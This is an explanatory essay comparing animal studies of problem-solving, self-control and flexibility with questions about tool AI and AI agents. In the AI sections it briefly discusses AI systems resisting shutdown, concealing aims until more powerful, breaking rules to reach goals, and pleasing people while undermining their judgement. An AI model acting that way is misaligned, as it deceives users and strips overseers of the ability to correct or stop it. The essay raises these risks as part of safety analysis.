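The researchers then compared each species' results with its brain size and its record of innovation in the wild. Biologists often publish a report when they see a bird eat something new or get food in a new way, and a database collects thousands of these reports. Audet and colleagues corrected the numbers for how much scientists had studied each species, since less-studied species tend to have fewer reported innovations. They also counted new techniques separately from new foods, because a new technique probably takes some ingenuity, while a bird can try an unfamiliar berry without solving any problem.

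Species that solved the puzzles in fewer attempts had more technical innovations recorded outside the laboratory and larger brains, both in absolute terms and relative to body size, but they did not have significantly more food innovations. Performance on the cylinder task and the two learning tests was unrelated to either kind of innovation or to brain size. Performance on the cylinder task was also unrelated to performance on the puzzles. Across species, only the two learning tests were correlated with each other.

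Technical innovation was significantly related to performance on the puzzles (p = 0.02) but not on the cylinder (p = 0.83). Both p-values are corrected for multiple tests, and values under 0.05 conventionally count as significant. Bigger-brained species tended to need slightly more trials on the cylinder, although that could easily be chance. The results for the puzzles held up after the researchers accounted for shyness, fear of new objects, diet and whether the birds were wild or domesticated.

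Audet and colleagues conclude that trying many different movements matters more for inventing a technique than holding back a first response that doesn't work. One reason may be that pecking and pulling at everything in sight helps a bird open an unfamiliar container but hinders it with a transparent cylinder. In their results, shyer birds did worse on the puzzles but better on the cylinder.

This is the most direct evidence that problem-solving and inhibition can vary separately across species, but it doesn't prove that they are unrelated. With 15 species, even a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The birds also all weighed 85 grams or less, which excludes crows and ravens. In 2016, Kabadayi and colleagues found that larger brains predicted better cylinder scores across ten bird species, including the crows, ravens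 and jackdaws they had tested themselves. In the 15-species study, a bird's inhibition score also partly reflected how quickly it learned, because the score depended on how soon the bird got seven trials right in a row.

### Is some inhibition unique to monkeys and apes?

Dunbar and Shultz (2025) divide species very differently. In *Self-control has a social role in primates*, they reanalyse data from earlier experiments, including MacLean's, and argue that the usual tests measure at least two abilities. One is *strategic inhibition*, or suppressing a tempting action to get a better option later. The other is understanding how physical objects work.

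Dunbar and Shultz first looked at seven primate species that had taken five tests. Scores on the A-not-B task correlated with willingness to wait for food, while scores on three tests that involved reaching around something formed a separate group. Dunbar and Shultz put the cylinder task with this second group, as a test of causal reasoning. They also found that primates with better A-not-B scores lived in larger groups and travelled further each day, but diet had little to do with the scores. Their explanation is that a monkey in a stable group often has to stop feeding when the others move on, or it will lose them.

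Dunbar and Shultz then compared A-not-B scores from MacLean's wider sample with chance. The test used three containers, so an animal choosing at random would be right a third of the time. Only monkeys and apes did significantly better than that, while lemurs and their relatives, rodents and birds did not. Dunbar and Shultz take this as support for a proposal by Richard Passingham and Steven Wise that self-control depends on the frontal pole, a brain region found only in monkeys, apes and humans.

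Crows and ravens are hard to reconcile with this, because they have no frontal pole and yet match apes on the cylinder task. If the task measures causal reasoning, as Dunbar and Shultz argue, there is no contradiction, because crows are good at causal reasoning. But several parrot species are good at it too, and the parrots that Kabadayi and colleagues tested on the task were correct less than half the time, so something other than poor causal reasoning must have held them back.

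Crows can also wait for better food. Brucks and colleagues cite experiments in which crows held out for up to 640 seconds, compared with 480 for chimpanzees and 600 for long-tailed macaques. The procedures differed, so the exact order means little, but the crows were clearly in the same range. Dunbar and Shultz use willingness to wait as a measure of strategic inhibition when they analyse primates. Later they list delay of gratification among the foraging skills that may be widespread in animals, and mention that cuttlefish do well at it. If waiting counts as strategic inhibition in primates, excluding crows would require a good reason.

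The A-not-B data are also sparse outside the primates. Kabadayi and colleagues noted in 2016 that each animal had only one test trial and that only four of MacLean's seven bird species took the test. They also cited an experiment in which New Caledonian crows did significantly better on the task after training in following the movements of a human hand, so a bird that fails may simply not have followed the hand.

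The same problem probably affected elephants, which did poorly on MacLean's A-not-B task despite their large brains. Asian elephants rely less on sight than on smell, hearing and touch. *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* (Hope, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on a task that suited them better. The elephants learned to reach round an opaque box to get fruit, and they did about as well when the box was transparent and had holes in the front that let the smell out. This result alone could mean that the sight and smell of the fruit didn't tempt them much. But when the researchers turned the box so that its opening faced another way, the elephants slowed down at first and then quickly improved, which suggests that they were overcoming a habit.

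Dunbar and Shultz accept that researchers need to test more species. But if they are right, the case for separating problem-solving from inhibition would be stronger, because crows would be outstanding problem-solvers that lack one of the main forms of inhibition.

### Does problem-solving depend on inhibition?

Many psychologists think that a good problem-solver has to be good at inhibition. In a widely used scheme by Adele Diamond, which Rössler and Auersperg adopt, inhibitory control is one of three core mental functions, along with flexibility and working memory. Problem-solving, planning and reasoning are higher functions that build on them. This is plausible, since an animal whose first attempt fails can't try anything else until it stops repeating that attempt. Waiting matters for planning too, since a raven that couldn't resist a small treat would have no use for a tool that will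 get it a bigger one tomorrow.

Other evidence suggests that better problem-solving species are better at inhibition. Loyant and colleagues cite four studies that link inhibition to problem-solving in animals, and others that link it to intelligence in people. Audet and colleagues acknowledge that, among the 23 primate species in MacLean's sample, those with better inhibition also had larger brains and more recorded innovations. Apes and crows are among the best animals at both inhibition and problem-solving. Loyant and colleagues caution that these findings are correlations, and that a third factor could improve both abilities.

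The songbird results count against a strong version of this view, in which more inhibition always means better problem-solving. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which an animal needs a minimum of inhibition and gains little from more. Perhaps every species that Audet and colleagues tested had enough inhibition to give up on a movement that wasn't working, and they differed in problem-solving because some tried more alternative movements than others.

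That minimum probably depends on the consequences of a mistake. The parrots in the cylinder task took about five seconds on average to get their walnut, including the trials in which they hit the tube first, so hitting it lowered their scores but hardly delayed the food. In Audet's puzzles, a bird could peck at the wrong part of a lid for several minutes and still succeed. Loyant and colleagues describe a less forgiving test, in which food sits behind one of two swing doors. Pushing the door in front of the food knocks it out of reach, so the animal has to go through the other door. An impulsive animal fails a problem like that even if it could have thought of many solutions. The evidence that good problem-solvers can be poor at inhibition therefore comes mainly from problems that let an animal try again.

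## Are good problem-solvers also flexible?

*Flexible control* means changing a strategy when it stops working or when the situation changes. An animal that fails at a problem needs it to try something different the next time. Pursuing a goal for long is hard without flexible control. For example, someone who wants bread and finds the bakery shut has to look for it elsewhere.

Biologists often treat flexibility as part of what makes an animal good at solving problems. If they are right, the best problem-solvers should also be the quickest to change their approach. The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from studies of fewer than ten animals.

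### Two ways to test flexibility

In a *reversal learning* test, an experimenter sets out a gold tube and a silver tube and always hides food in the gold one. Once the animal reliably picks gold, the experimenter starts hiding the food in the silver tube and counts how many trials the animal takes to switch. The A-not-B task is similar, except that the animal watches the food move, whereas in reversal learning it can only discover the change by picking the wrong tube.

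In reversal learning, an animal has to stop choosing the previously rewarded colour and keep trying the other one. Many researchers use the task to test inhibition because of the first requirement. *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird* (Logan, 2016) cites an experiment in which rats genetically modified to have better inhibition reversed no faster than ordinary rats, which suggests that inhibition is not the main difficulty.

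A *multi-access box* is a puzzle with several solutions. *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts to validate measures* (McCune, Blaisdell and colleagues, 2023) describes a transparent one with food on a pedestal inside. A bird could get the food by opening a window and reaching in, turning a shovel, pulling a string or pushing a stick. Once the bird had mastered one method, the experimenters disabled it and timed how long the bird took to try another. The box gives separate scores for problem-solving (how many methods the bird discovers) and flexibility (how soon it switches).

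### Grackles

Great-tailed grackles have spread from Central America far into North America in little more than a century, mostly by living alongside people. This suggests that they are flexible, so Logan caught eight in Santa Barbara, California, and tested them with the gold and silver tubes. They learned to pick gold in 31 trials on average. Seven later learned the reversal in 91 trials on average, which is fast for a bird.

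Logan scored each bird's flexibility by how many more trials it needed for the reversal than for the original colour. These scores did not correlate significantly with how quickly the birds had learned the original colour, which Logan calls problem-solving speed (correlation −0.50, p = 0.25). If anything, fast learners were less flexible. But the scoring exaggerates this pattern, because subtracting the original trials makes slow learners look more flexible. Without the subtraction, the same seven birds' trial counts for the original colour and the reversal correlate at only about −0.17. With seven birds, a correlation has to be nearly 0.8 to be significant, so neither result is strong evidence about grackles in general. Learning which colour hides the food is also a fairly easy problem.

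In Logan's other, harder test, a peanut floated out of reach in a tube of water, and a bird could bring it closer by pushing objects in. Heavy objects raised the water about twice as much as light ones, and four of the six grackles that took the test preferred them. Logan then fitted magnets to the tube, so that heavy objects stuck to the side above the water and only light ones could raise its level. Two of the four birds that had preferred heavy objects lost that preference, but neither came to prefer light ones. A third kept pushing in heavy objects. The fourth and a bird that had shown no preference earlier became fascinated by the magnet, and kept sticking heavy objects to it and trying to pull them off.

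The grackles that adjusted to the magnets were not the quickest to reverse the colours (correlation −0.44, p = 0.45). Logan takes this as a sign that flexibility in one setting may be independent of flexibility in another. However, the comparison covers only five birds, including the two that were playing with the magnet.

Later work on grackles found more of a connection. McCune and colleagues compared how quickly 15 birds switched colours in reversal learning with how quickly they switched methods on two multi-access boxes. Birds that were fast on one test tended to be fast on the others. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 36% of the variation (p = 0.01), with a plausible range of 10% to 64%. They also cite an experiment by their own group in which repeated colour reversals made grackles more flexible, and that flexibility improved their problem-solving on a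 multi-access box. This experiment is better evidence of a real link than the correlation among 15 birds, because it changed the birds' flexibility.

Even so, flexibility doesn't guarantee inventiveness. In *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors* (2016), Logan notes that grackles are among the fastest birds at reversal learning, yet the birds in Santa Barbara never worked out how to pull up food on a string or use a stick as a tool, though many other species do one or the other. The grackles failed with the stick even after a person had shown them how.

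Results from other species also conflict. Logan cites studies of Indian mynas and Florida scrub-jays in which the fastest learners were the slowest to reverse. *Learning and motor inhibitory control in crows and domestic chickens* (Wascher, Allen and Szipl, 2021) found the opposite in seven crows, where fast learners were also fast at reversing (correlation 0.86), and no clear relationship in six chickens (−0.14). The crows were far better than the chickens at the cylinder task but no quicker at reversal learning.

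### Kea, crows and persistence

Kea (mountain parrots from New Zealand) and New Caledonian crows are both known as brilliant problem-solvers. In 2011, Alice Auersperg and colleagues gave six kea and five crows a multi-access box with four solutions, two of which required a tool. Only one bird of each species mastered all four. The kea started exploring sooner, found solutions faster and switched sooner when a solution stopped working. The crows, which use tools in the wild, were better with the stick tool.

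By this measure the kea were more flexible, but it's hard to say how much of that was due to control. A bird that has already pulled at every part of a box has something else to try when its favourite method fails. The crows were warier of the box and handled it less, so they may have known of fewer alternatives, even if they were just as ready to give up on a method that no longer worked.

Persistence can have a similar effect. Logan points out that researchers use the word both for working at all parts of a puzzle and for repeating one action before trying another. Among eight grackles given the stick puzzle, those that interacted with it more also used a wider range of movements (correlation 0.90). This gives a bird more chances to stumble on a solution. But in reversal learning, the bird has only two options and strongly prefers the wrong one, so repeating its choice just produces errors.

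Two of the grackles show how a puzzle could favour a persistent bird while a reversal test favours a flexible one. Batido approached or touched the stick puzzle 4,047 times and tried 15 different movements. He also kept pushing heavy objects into the magnetic tube, and was the only bird that never finished the colour reversal. Michelada approached or touched the puzzle 18 times, tried one movement, and needed the fewest extra trials to reverse. These two are extreme cases, and across the seven birds with a reversal score, persistence and flexibility were not significantly related.

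If persistence matters this much, some puzzles may be weaker tests of problem-solving than they seem. McCune and colleagues cite a study of pheasants whose success on several puzzles depended on persistence and motivation, with no sign that cognitive ability made a difference. That might help explain why, among the 15 songbird species that Audet and colleagues compared, the species best at opening containers were not significantly better at reversal learning.

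### Is control one ability or several?

Psychologists use the term *executive functions* for abilities that help keep behaviour directed at a goal. In Diamond's scheme, the three core functions are inhibition, working memory and flexibility. To test flexibility, psychologists usually measure *shifting*, or moving attention from one rule or feature to another. If all three functions came from a single ability, an animal that did well on one test would probably do well on the others.

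To find out, researchers give the same individuals many tests and look at whether those who score high on one test also tend to score high on others. They often use *factor analysis*, a statistical method that estimates how much of the variation in scores a few underlying abilities could explain.

*The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* (Völter, Reindl and colleagues, 2022) used nine tests with 55 chimpanzees and 185 children, three each for inhibition, working memory and shifting. In one inhibition test, participants had to choose an opaque box over a transparent one containing a visible reward they couldn't get at. In one working memory test, they had to remember where a reward was while searching for another. In one shifting test, they had to pick a different cup depending on which shelf the cups were on.

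Correlations among the tests of inhibition, working memory and shifting were low to moderate, and tests of different functions were as likely to correlate as tests of the same one. If the three were distinct abilities, tests of the same one should have correlated most strongly. A single common factor explained 16% of the variation among the children and 19% among the chimpanzees, so most of the variation had other causes. In the chimpanzees, shifting and memory were somewhat related to each other and inhibition was separate, but there were too few animals to confirm this. Völter and colleagues suggest that executive functions may be skills that depend on the situation and the individual's motivation and knowledge, rather than fixed capacities that apply to every task.

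Macaques gave a tidier result. Wen, Malchin and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes*, had six monkeys do the same four touchscreen tasks in more than 50 sessions each. The monkeys fell into three profiles:

- Two were weak at shifting and working memory.
- Three were weak at inhibition.
- One was better than the others at everything.

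Factor analysis of the scores produced four factors: shifting, updating working memory, and two forms of inhibition, one for distractions on the screen and one for interference from previously learned rules. Shifting was modestly correlated with working memory (0.28) but not significantly with either form of inhibition. A monkey could therefore pick up a new rule quickly and still be easily distracted by a flashing cue. But a profile with only one member describes only that monkey, and Wen and colleagues present the four factors as a hypothesis for larger studies. One monkey excelled at everything, which would also fit the idea of a general ability.

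In *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks*, Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017) gave 67 pet dogs up to five tests, including reversal learning and waiting for a better treat. In another, a dog could see sausage in a transparent box and had to turn away from it to press a buzzer that opened the box. No two tests were significantly correlated, and the strongest of the ten correlations was only 0.28. The dogs' detailed behaviour showed three patterns, which the researchers labelled persistency, compulsivity and decision speed, and none of these is a general ability to hold back.

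A study of border collies, *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* (Müller, Riemer and colleagues, 2016), had less clear results. It used three tests of inhibition, such as waiting for permission to eat a treat, and found weak positive correlations between them, from 0.23 to 0.45. On physical problems, dogs with better inhibition did better in the early sessions of a task that involved seeing which food was resting on a support, but worse on a task that involved judging size. Both effects only just reached significance, and Müller and colleagues accept that one may be due to chance. If both are real, inhibition can help with one physical problem and hinder another.

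### Evidence for a general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *general intelligence*, or *g*. If animals have something similar, problem-solving and control might share much of their basis. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017) and concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with a general factor. They also warned that a statistical factor is not necessarily intelligence, particularly in primates, and proposed ways to test whether it is.

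The best evidence against separate abilities comes from wild Australian magpies. In 2018, Benjamin Ashton and colleagues reported that birds that did well on one of four tests tended to do well on the others. The tests measured inhibition (using a transparent cylinder), learning (a colour association), flexibility (reversing that association) and memory (where food was). Magpies in larger groups scored higher, and females with higher scores raised more young. Loyant and colleagues add that magpies tested on the cylinder and reversal tasks as juveniles performed similarly as adults, so the differences between birds were not just day-to-day variation.

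Unlike the songbirds' containers and the multi-access boxes, none of the four magpie tests required the bird to invent a solution. The study therefore shows that several kinds of learning and control can go together, but not that inventive birds have more control. Something other than intelligence could also raise all the scores. For example, a hungry or confident bird might pay more attention to every test, although hunger alone is unlikely to last from youth to adulthood.

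Results on different inhibition tasks also tend to be more closely related in larger studies. Loyant and colleagues cite a study of 552 dogs in which the cylinder task and two other detour tasks reflected a common factor, and an analysis of more than 33,000 people in which different measures of inhibition were moderately correlated. Some of the smaller studies may therefore have missed a real link.

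### How unreliable tests can hide a link

A dog's score on a test depends partly on its ability and partly on whether it is hungry, tired or distracted that day. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between individuals. It runs from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where there is no noise at all. Noise in one test has nothing to do with noise in another, so it weakens the correlation between them. The expected size of the observed correlation is

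observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

Suppose that tests of flexibility and problem-solving have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. Even if both measured exactly the same ability, their scores would be expected to correlate at only about 0.45, the square root of 0.4 × 0.5. If the true correlation between the two abilities is 0.6, which is fairly strong, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.6 × 0.45, or about 0.27. A researcher who sees 0.27 might well conclude that the abilities are barely related. With 55 animals, the number of chimpanzees in the study by Völter and colleagues, that result would have only about an even chance of being statistically significant.

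Reliabilities this low are realistic. When McCune and colleagues gave nine grackles six to eleven colour reversals each, consistent differences between birds explained only about 13% of the variation in how long a reversal took. If the single reversal in Logan's experiment was no more reliable than that, a true correlation of 0.6 with a perfectly measured ability would have shown up as about 0.22, which is too weak to detect with seven birds.

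After reviewing 143 papers, Loyant and colleagues concluded that few researchers check whether their tests of inhibition are reliable, and that it may be premature to say that inhibition consists of several abilities. The magpies' scores were stable over time, but those of New Zealand robins tested on the cylinder task a year apart were not. Loyant and colleagues suggest that recording how long an animal waits may be more reliable than recording whether it passes or fails. Tests that are too easy or too hard also make it difficult to relate individual differences in inhibition to other measures. Great apes, for example, score close to 100% on the cylinder task, so their scores hardly differ.

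But unreliability can't explain all the evidence for separate abilities. The macaques' accuracy scores had reliabilities of at least 0.96, and shifting was still only weakly related to inhibition, though only six animals were tested. Among the dogs tested by Brucks and colleagues, the typical correlation was only about 0.1, positive or negative. For unreliability to shrink a true correlation of 0.6 to that size, the tests' reliabilities would have to be around 0.2. In the songbird study, each species' score was an average over at least 12 birds, so much of the day-to-day variation in individual birds' performance would have cancelled out.

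The 2016 grackle results are therefore too weak to show that problem-solving and flexibility can be separated. The songbird results are better evidence, because those birds were given real puzzles as well as a reversal test, but they are not conclusive. The animal studies do give good reason to reject the idea that control is a single quantity that rises with problem-solving. A species or an individual can be inventive, quick to drop a failed approach, or hard to distract, and being good at one of these only roughly predicts being good at the others.

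## What does the animal evidence show about AI?

*Tool AI* is AI that supplies answers, predictions or plans and leaves the choice and the action to people. The route planner is a simple example, and Scientist AI would be a very advanced one. Animals that solve puzzles well but control themselves badly look like encouraging evidence for such designs, because they suggest that capability and agency have already come apart in nature. Written out, the argument has four premises:

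1. In animals, problem-solving capability varies partly independently of inhibition and flexible control.
2. An animal with less inhibition and flexible control has less agency.
3. If capability and agency vary partly independently, a system can have a great deal of capability and almost no agency.
4. What holds for animals in this respect also holds for AI.

It would follow that engineers could build a highly capable AI with almost no agency.

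Research on songbirds, parrots and monkeys gives reasonable support to the claim that problem-solving and control vary partly independently, although the magpie results are evidence against it and many of the tests are unreliable. The rest of the argument is much weaker.

### An impulsive animal still has goals

Inhibition and flexible control are measures of how well an animal manages its goals, and they can't show whether it has any.

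The tests only work on animals that want something, so experimenters bait the cylinder with food that the animal likes. A parrot that didn't care about walnuts would ignore the tube and get no score, rather than a low one. An animal with weak control can even try unusually hard, as Batido did, the grackle that never finished the colour reversal.

Levin and Resnik list 26 characteristics of intelligent agents, with persistence, planning, delayed gratification and problem-solving as separate entries. Only persistence and the ability to reach a goal from different starting points are essential in their scheme. An animal that can't wait for a better reward is therefore still an agent, though a less sophisticated one.

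The AI counterpart of a parrot that grabs at the tube would be an impulsive agent, not a tool. It would favour certain outcomes and be bad at holding back or changing course. It might be safer than a patient agent in some ways, since it would probably struggle to carry out a long plan or to conceal its aims until it had more power. But it would also be more likely to break a rule that stood between it and its goal. Tool AI is meant to have no reason to work against the people in charge of it, whereas an impulsive agent could have such a reason and lack only the self-control to act on it effectively.

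Research on habits and brain injuries comes closer to testing for goals. People with auto-activation deficit start almost nothing unless someone prompts them. They resemble a tool AI more than parrots do, but even they have preferences.

### No clever animal has zero agency

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* describes purposeful behaviour as the defining feature of animals, including the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which navigates by following chemicals. Tomasello's model, as outlined in OpenEvo's *Tomasello's Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency*, is stricter and places a class of "animate (non-agentive) actors" below the goal-directed agents. But the apes, crows and parrots that do well on puzzles are far above that class. They also all have bodies, so none of them is nearly as limited in what it can do as a program that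 can only display text.

Suppose a survey of a thousand petrol cars found that top speed was unrelated to the size of the fuel tank. Because every car surveyed had a tank, the survey couldn't show whether a car can be fast without one. Petrol cars can't move without a tank, although electric cars can be fast without one.

The animal studies have the same limitation. Even if they found no correlation between problem-solving and control, this would not show that an animal could solve problems without any agency. Control could be essential to problem-solving and still not explain differences in performance among animals that all have enough of it.

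Chai and Railton argue that intelligence and agency had to evolve together, and that flexible intelligence grew out of simple agency. Even a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system, shows simple agency when it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a suitable place to attach itself to a reef. If Chai and Railton are right, biologists will never find an intelligent animal without goals, even if machines can be intelligent without them.

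### Evolution and training select for different things

Eric Drexler, who has long argued for developing AI as a collection of services rather than as an agent, doubts that animals are a good guide to AI. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he points out that natural selection acts on whole organisms, so animals have their mental abilities because those abilities, or traits genetically tied to them, helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Training a model adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on a task, without regard to the model's own survival. Drexler concludes that intelligence and goals were inseparable only in minds that evolved.

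This objection weakens the animal evidence for both sides. If Drexler is right, the fact that every clever animal pursues goals is weak evidence that a clever machine must do so, and a clever animal with poor self-control is equally weak evidence that a machine could solve problems without pursuing goals.

Drexler prefers to compare AI development with the breeding of dogs, cattle and horses. People selected these animals for usefulness, often at the expense of traits they would have needed in the wild. He expects similar selection to make AI systems very good at pleasing people, which he considers dangerous because a system can please people while undermining their judgement. Breeding changed what dogs want, but it did not produce dogs that want nothing. The comparison therefore gives more support to the hope that developers can shape an AI's goals than to the hope that they can build an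 AI without any.

*The Selfish Machine* quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same difference. He argues that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. But even without a survival instinct, almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist shutdown. Drexler accepts this reasoning, but stresses that it applies only to systems that act on goals of their own, not to those that merely reason about goals. He also accepts that a model can learn goal-directed behaviour by imitating the people in its training data, or through reinforcement learning. But he claims that such behaviour depends on how developers build and train a system, so they can influence it.

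The difference between evolution and training could also disappear. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even ruthless market competition might not favour selfish AI, but warns of grave danger if superintelligent AIs ever reproduced and competed without human supervision. Natural selection would then act on them much as it does on animals.

### Slime moulds and ant colonies

One of the best candidates for problem-solving without agency is the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single yellow cell with millions of nuclei and no neurons. It can grow to 900 square centimetres, and it moves nutrients and chemical signals around its body through a network of tubes.

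Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000), in *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*, showed that the mould can find the shortest path through a maze. According to Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, they spread the mould through the whole maze and put food in two places, with four possible routes between them. The mould gradually withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes, leaving a single tube along the shortest one.

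No part of the mould has to compare the routes. Fluid flows back and forth through the tubes, and a tube that carries a lot of fluid gets thicker, while a tube that carries little wastes away. Ma, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks*, give a mathematical version of this rule. At each moment,

rate of change of D = q × |I| − λ × D.

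D is the thickness of a tube, which determines how easily fluid passes through it. I is the flow through the tube, q is how strongly flow thickens the tube, and λ is how quickly the tube decays. Flow is proportional to thickness divided by length, so if two equally thick tubes join the same two points, the one half as long carries twice as much fluid.

Suppose that a tube of length 1 and a tube of length 2 connect the same two pieces of food. Both tubes are 1 unit thick, and three units of fluid pass between the pieces of food at each step. The short tube carries two units and the long tube carries one. If q and λ are both 0.1 per step, the short tube's thickness grows to 1.1, while the long tube gains as much as it loses and stays at 1. The short tube then takes a larger share of the flow, leaving the long tube with about 0.94 units, too little to maintain its thickness. The long tube shrinks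 at every later step until almost nothing is left of it.

Ants find short routes in a similar way. As they walk, they leave drops of an attractive scent called a pheromone. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* explains that a long route takes more time to walk, so ants pass along it less often and its scent evaporates first. Reid and his colleagues placed an Argentine ant nest and food at opposite ends of a maze with more than 32,000 possible routes. The ants formed a trail along the shortest route, and when the researchers blocked it, the ants formed another along the new shortest route. *Distributed algorithms from arboreal ants for the shortest path problem* (Garg, Shiragur and colleagues, 2023) describes tree-dwelling ants that solve a related problem in the wild without central control.

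These cases show that many small local adjustments can solve a problem without any individual planning the solution. Ma and colleagues separated the method from the organism with a computer simulation that applies the rule to the same maze. The simulation finds the shortest path, although it has no body and needs no food. It is a tool in the same sense as the route planner.

By contrast, the living slime mould regulates itself towards outcomes. Reid describes an experiment that offered it 11 foods with different ratios of protein to carbohydrate, none of them ideal. The mould spread itself over several foods in a combination close to its ideal ratio. It also avoids bright light, and will choose poor food in the dark over richer food in the light unless the richer food is at least five times as concentrated. It therefore favours some outcomes over others and behaves accordingly, which is a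 simple form of goal-directedness. Finding the short path let it feed in two places at once while remaining a single cell. An ant colony has no planner either, but it collects food, and Levin and Resnik count a group of ants that steers an object through a maze as an agent in its own right. Both cases are good evidence that solving a problem doesn't require planning, but the mould and the colony both still favour some outcomes over others.

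The mould's abilities are also easy to overstate. In one experiment, researchers put food on a plate in the positions of railway stations around Tokyo. After about 26 hours, the mould had formed a network comparable to the real railway in efficiency, total length and resistance to faults. But the researchers had first turned a transport problem into a feeding problem, and then interpreted the mould's tubes as railway lines. Dębińska (2026) finds in *Model organism as boundary object* that several similar projects equate the mould's networks with human ones through analogy, metaphor and equivocation.

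### Brains and AI agents are put together differently

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), Tomasello proposes that people who want to make AI more humanlike should study how biological agents evolved. He argues that the ancestors of humans had a series of distinct and increasingly complex architectures, and that humans then learned to act together by using language. An engineer who followed this order would begin with a feedback loop like a lizard's and add language and cooperation last.

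This plan for building better agents doesn't imply that every useful AI has to be an agent. Tomasello's claim about feedback loops covers only things that behave intelligently without outside direction. A person directs a tool AI by asking the question, checking the answer and deciding what to do next.

Today's AI agents came about in nearly the opposite order. Developers started with models that had learned from human language, and added goals, memory and feedback later. In *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, Sainburg and Weinreb (2026) argue that prediction in brains, by contrast, evolved because it improves control. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep an animal breathing and upright, while other circuits choose between actions or correct movements that are going wrong. The cortex, which makes flexible predictions, works through these older circuits and did not replace them. The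 parts of a brain that predict are therefore closely interwoven with the parts that move muscles, store memories and process sensations.

An AI agent, by contrast, has a boundary between the model and the scaffold. Sainburg and Weinreb call this boundary the *Cartesian cut*, after René Descartes's division between mind and body. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest train to Lyon. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools, and the model writes reasoning and a search command. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The scaffold also controls which tools the model can use, what information it keeps, how many times it can retry and when it must stop.

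The text the model learned from is a product of control, because people wrote down solutions and corrections they had discovered by acting. This partly answers Chai and Railton. A model may not have to act to become capable if it can learn from the records of people who did, but its capability still depends on those people's agency.

A developer can disconnect a model from its scaffold, and the model will still answer questions. Nobody could remove a raven's control over its behaviour and keep the part that solves puzzles. This separation is better evidence for tool AI than anything in the animal studies. It doesn't show that the model has no goals, however, because it concerns where control is located, not how developers trained the model. Sainburg and Weinreb note that a model trained by reinforcement learning can sit behind the same kind of boundary as one trained only to predict.

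Keeping control outside the model has drawbacks. Information about its situation has to reach the model through a narrow channel, usually as text, and seemingly trivial changes to the format can alter what the agent does. A model may also appear less capable than it is until someone improves the scaffold. And because it was trained on records of what people did, it may estimate its own chances of success poorly, so errors can build up over a long task.

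Sainburg and Weinreb describe two ways to move away from this arrangement. *Bounded services*, which include Scientist AI, leave control with people, though even a system that only gives advice can influence what they believe and choose. *Integrated agents* move more of the control into the model, which learns when to use a tool, retry or stop. Sainburg and Weinreb expect development to drift towards integrated agents unless people deliberately push against it. Integration could make agents more reliable but would give people fewer places to intervene. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave open whether keeping control outside the model limits how capable a system can become.

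*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) reserves "true" agency for systems with internal structures for goals, decisions and self-regulation. By that standard, an AI agent that relies on its scaffold for these things would hardly be an agent. This definition is too narrow for safety purposes, because a goal written into a scaffold can lead to harmful actions just as a goal inside the model can.

### Why a capability score isn't enough

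In animal studies, problem-solving and the various forms of control don't reliably rise and fall together, even though natural selection acted on both in whole animals that had to survive. There is even less reason to assume that they will do so in a machine trained on separate tasks.

A high score on a mathematics test therefore doesn't show whether an AI system will stop when told to, abandon a failing plan or keep working towards the same goal for a week. A system that does badly at one of these may still do well at the others. Researchers need to test each one separately and more than once, because a single session was often a poor measure of an animal's ability.

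Testing whether a system has goals requires a different kind of test. Outcome devaluation is a useful model, in which researchers change the value of an outcome and check whether behaviour changes too. With an AI agent, they could announce halfway through a task that the user no longer needs the result. If the agent stops, it is responding to what the user wants. If it continues, it may be following a routine, like an overtrained rat, or it may favour the result itself. To tell these apart, researchers could block its usual method and see whether it finds another way to the same result, as James's frog did under the jar. Finding another way would be evidence of a goal, but failing to would not rule one out, since the agent might just be inflexible.

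## Do current AI systems solve problems better than they pursue goals?

Most evidence about current AI systems comes from comparing how well they solve problems that others have set with how well they do long or open-ended work, where they have to decide what to do next. This is less direct than a devaluation test. If they did much better on the set problems, they would resemble Shallice and Burgess's patients, who could do individual errands but couldn't organize a list of them. There was such a gap in early 2026, but it shrank quickly, and what remains may have less to do with goals than with how easily a computer can mark the work.

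### Mathematics from a single prompt

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November, the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, wrote that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

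*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release from OpenAI in August, puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

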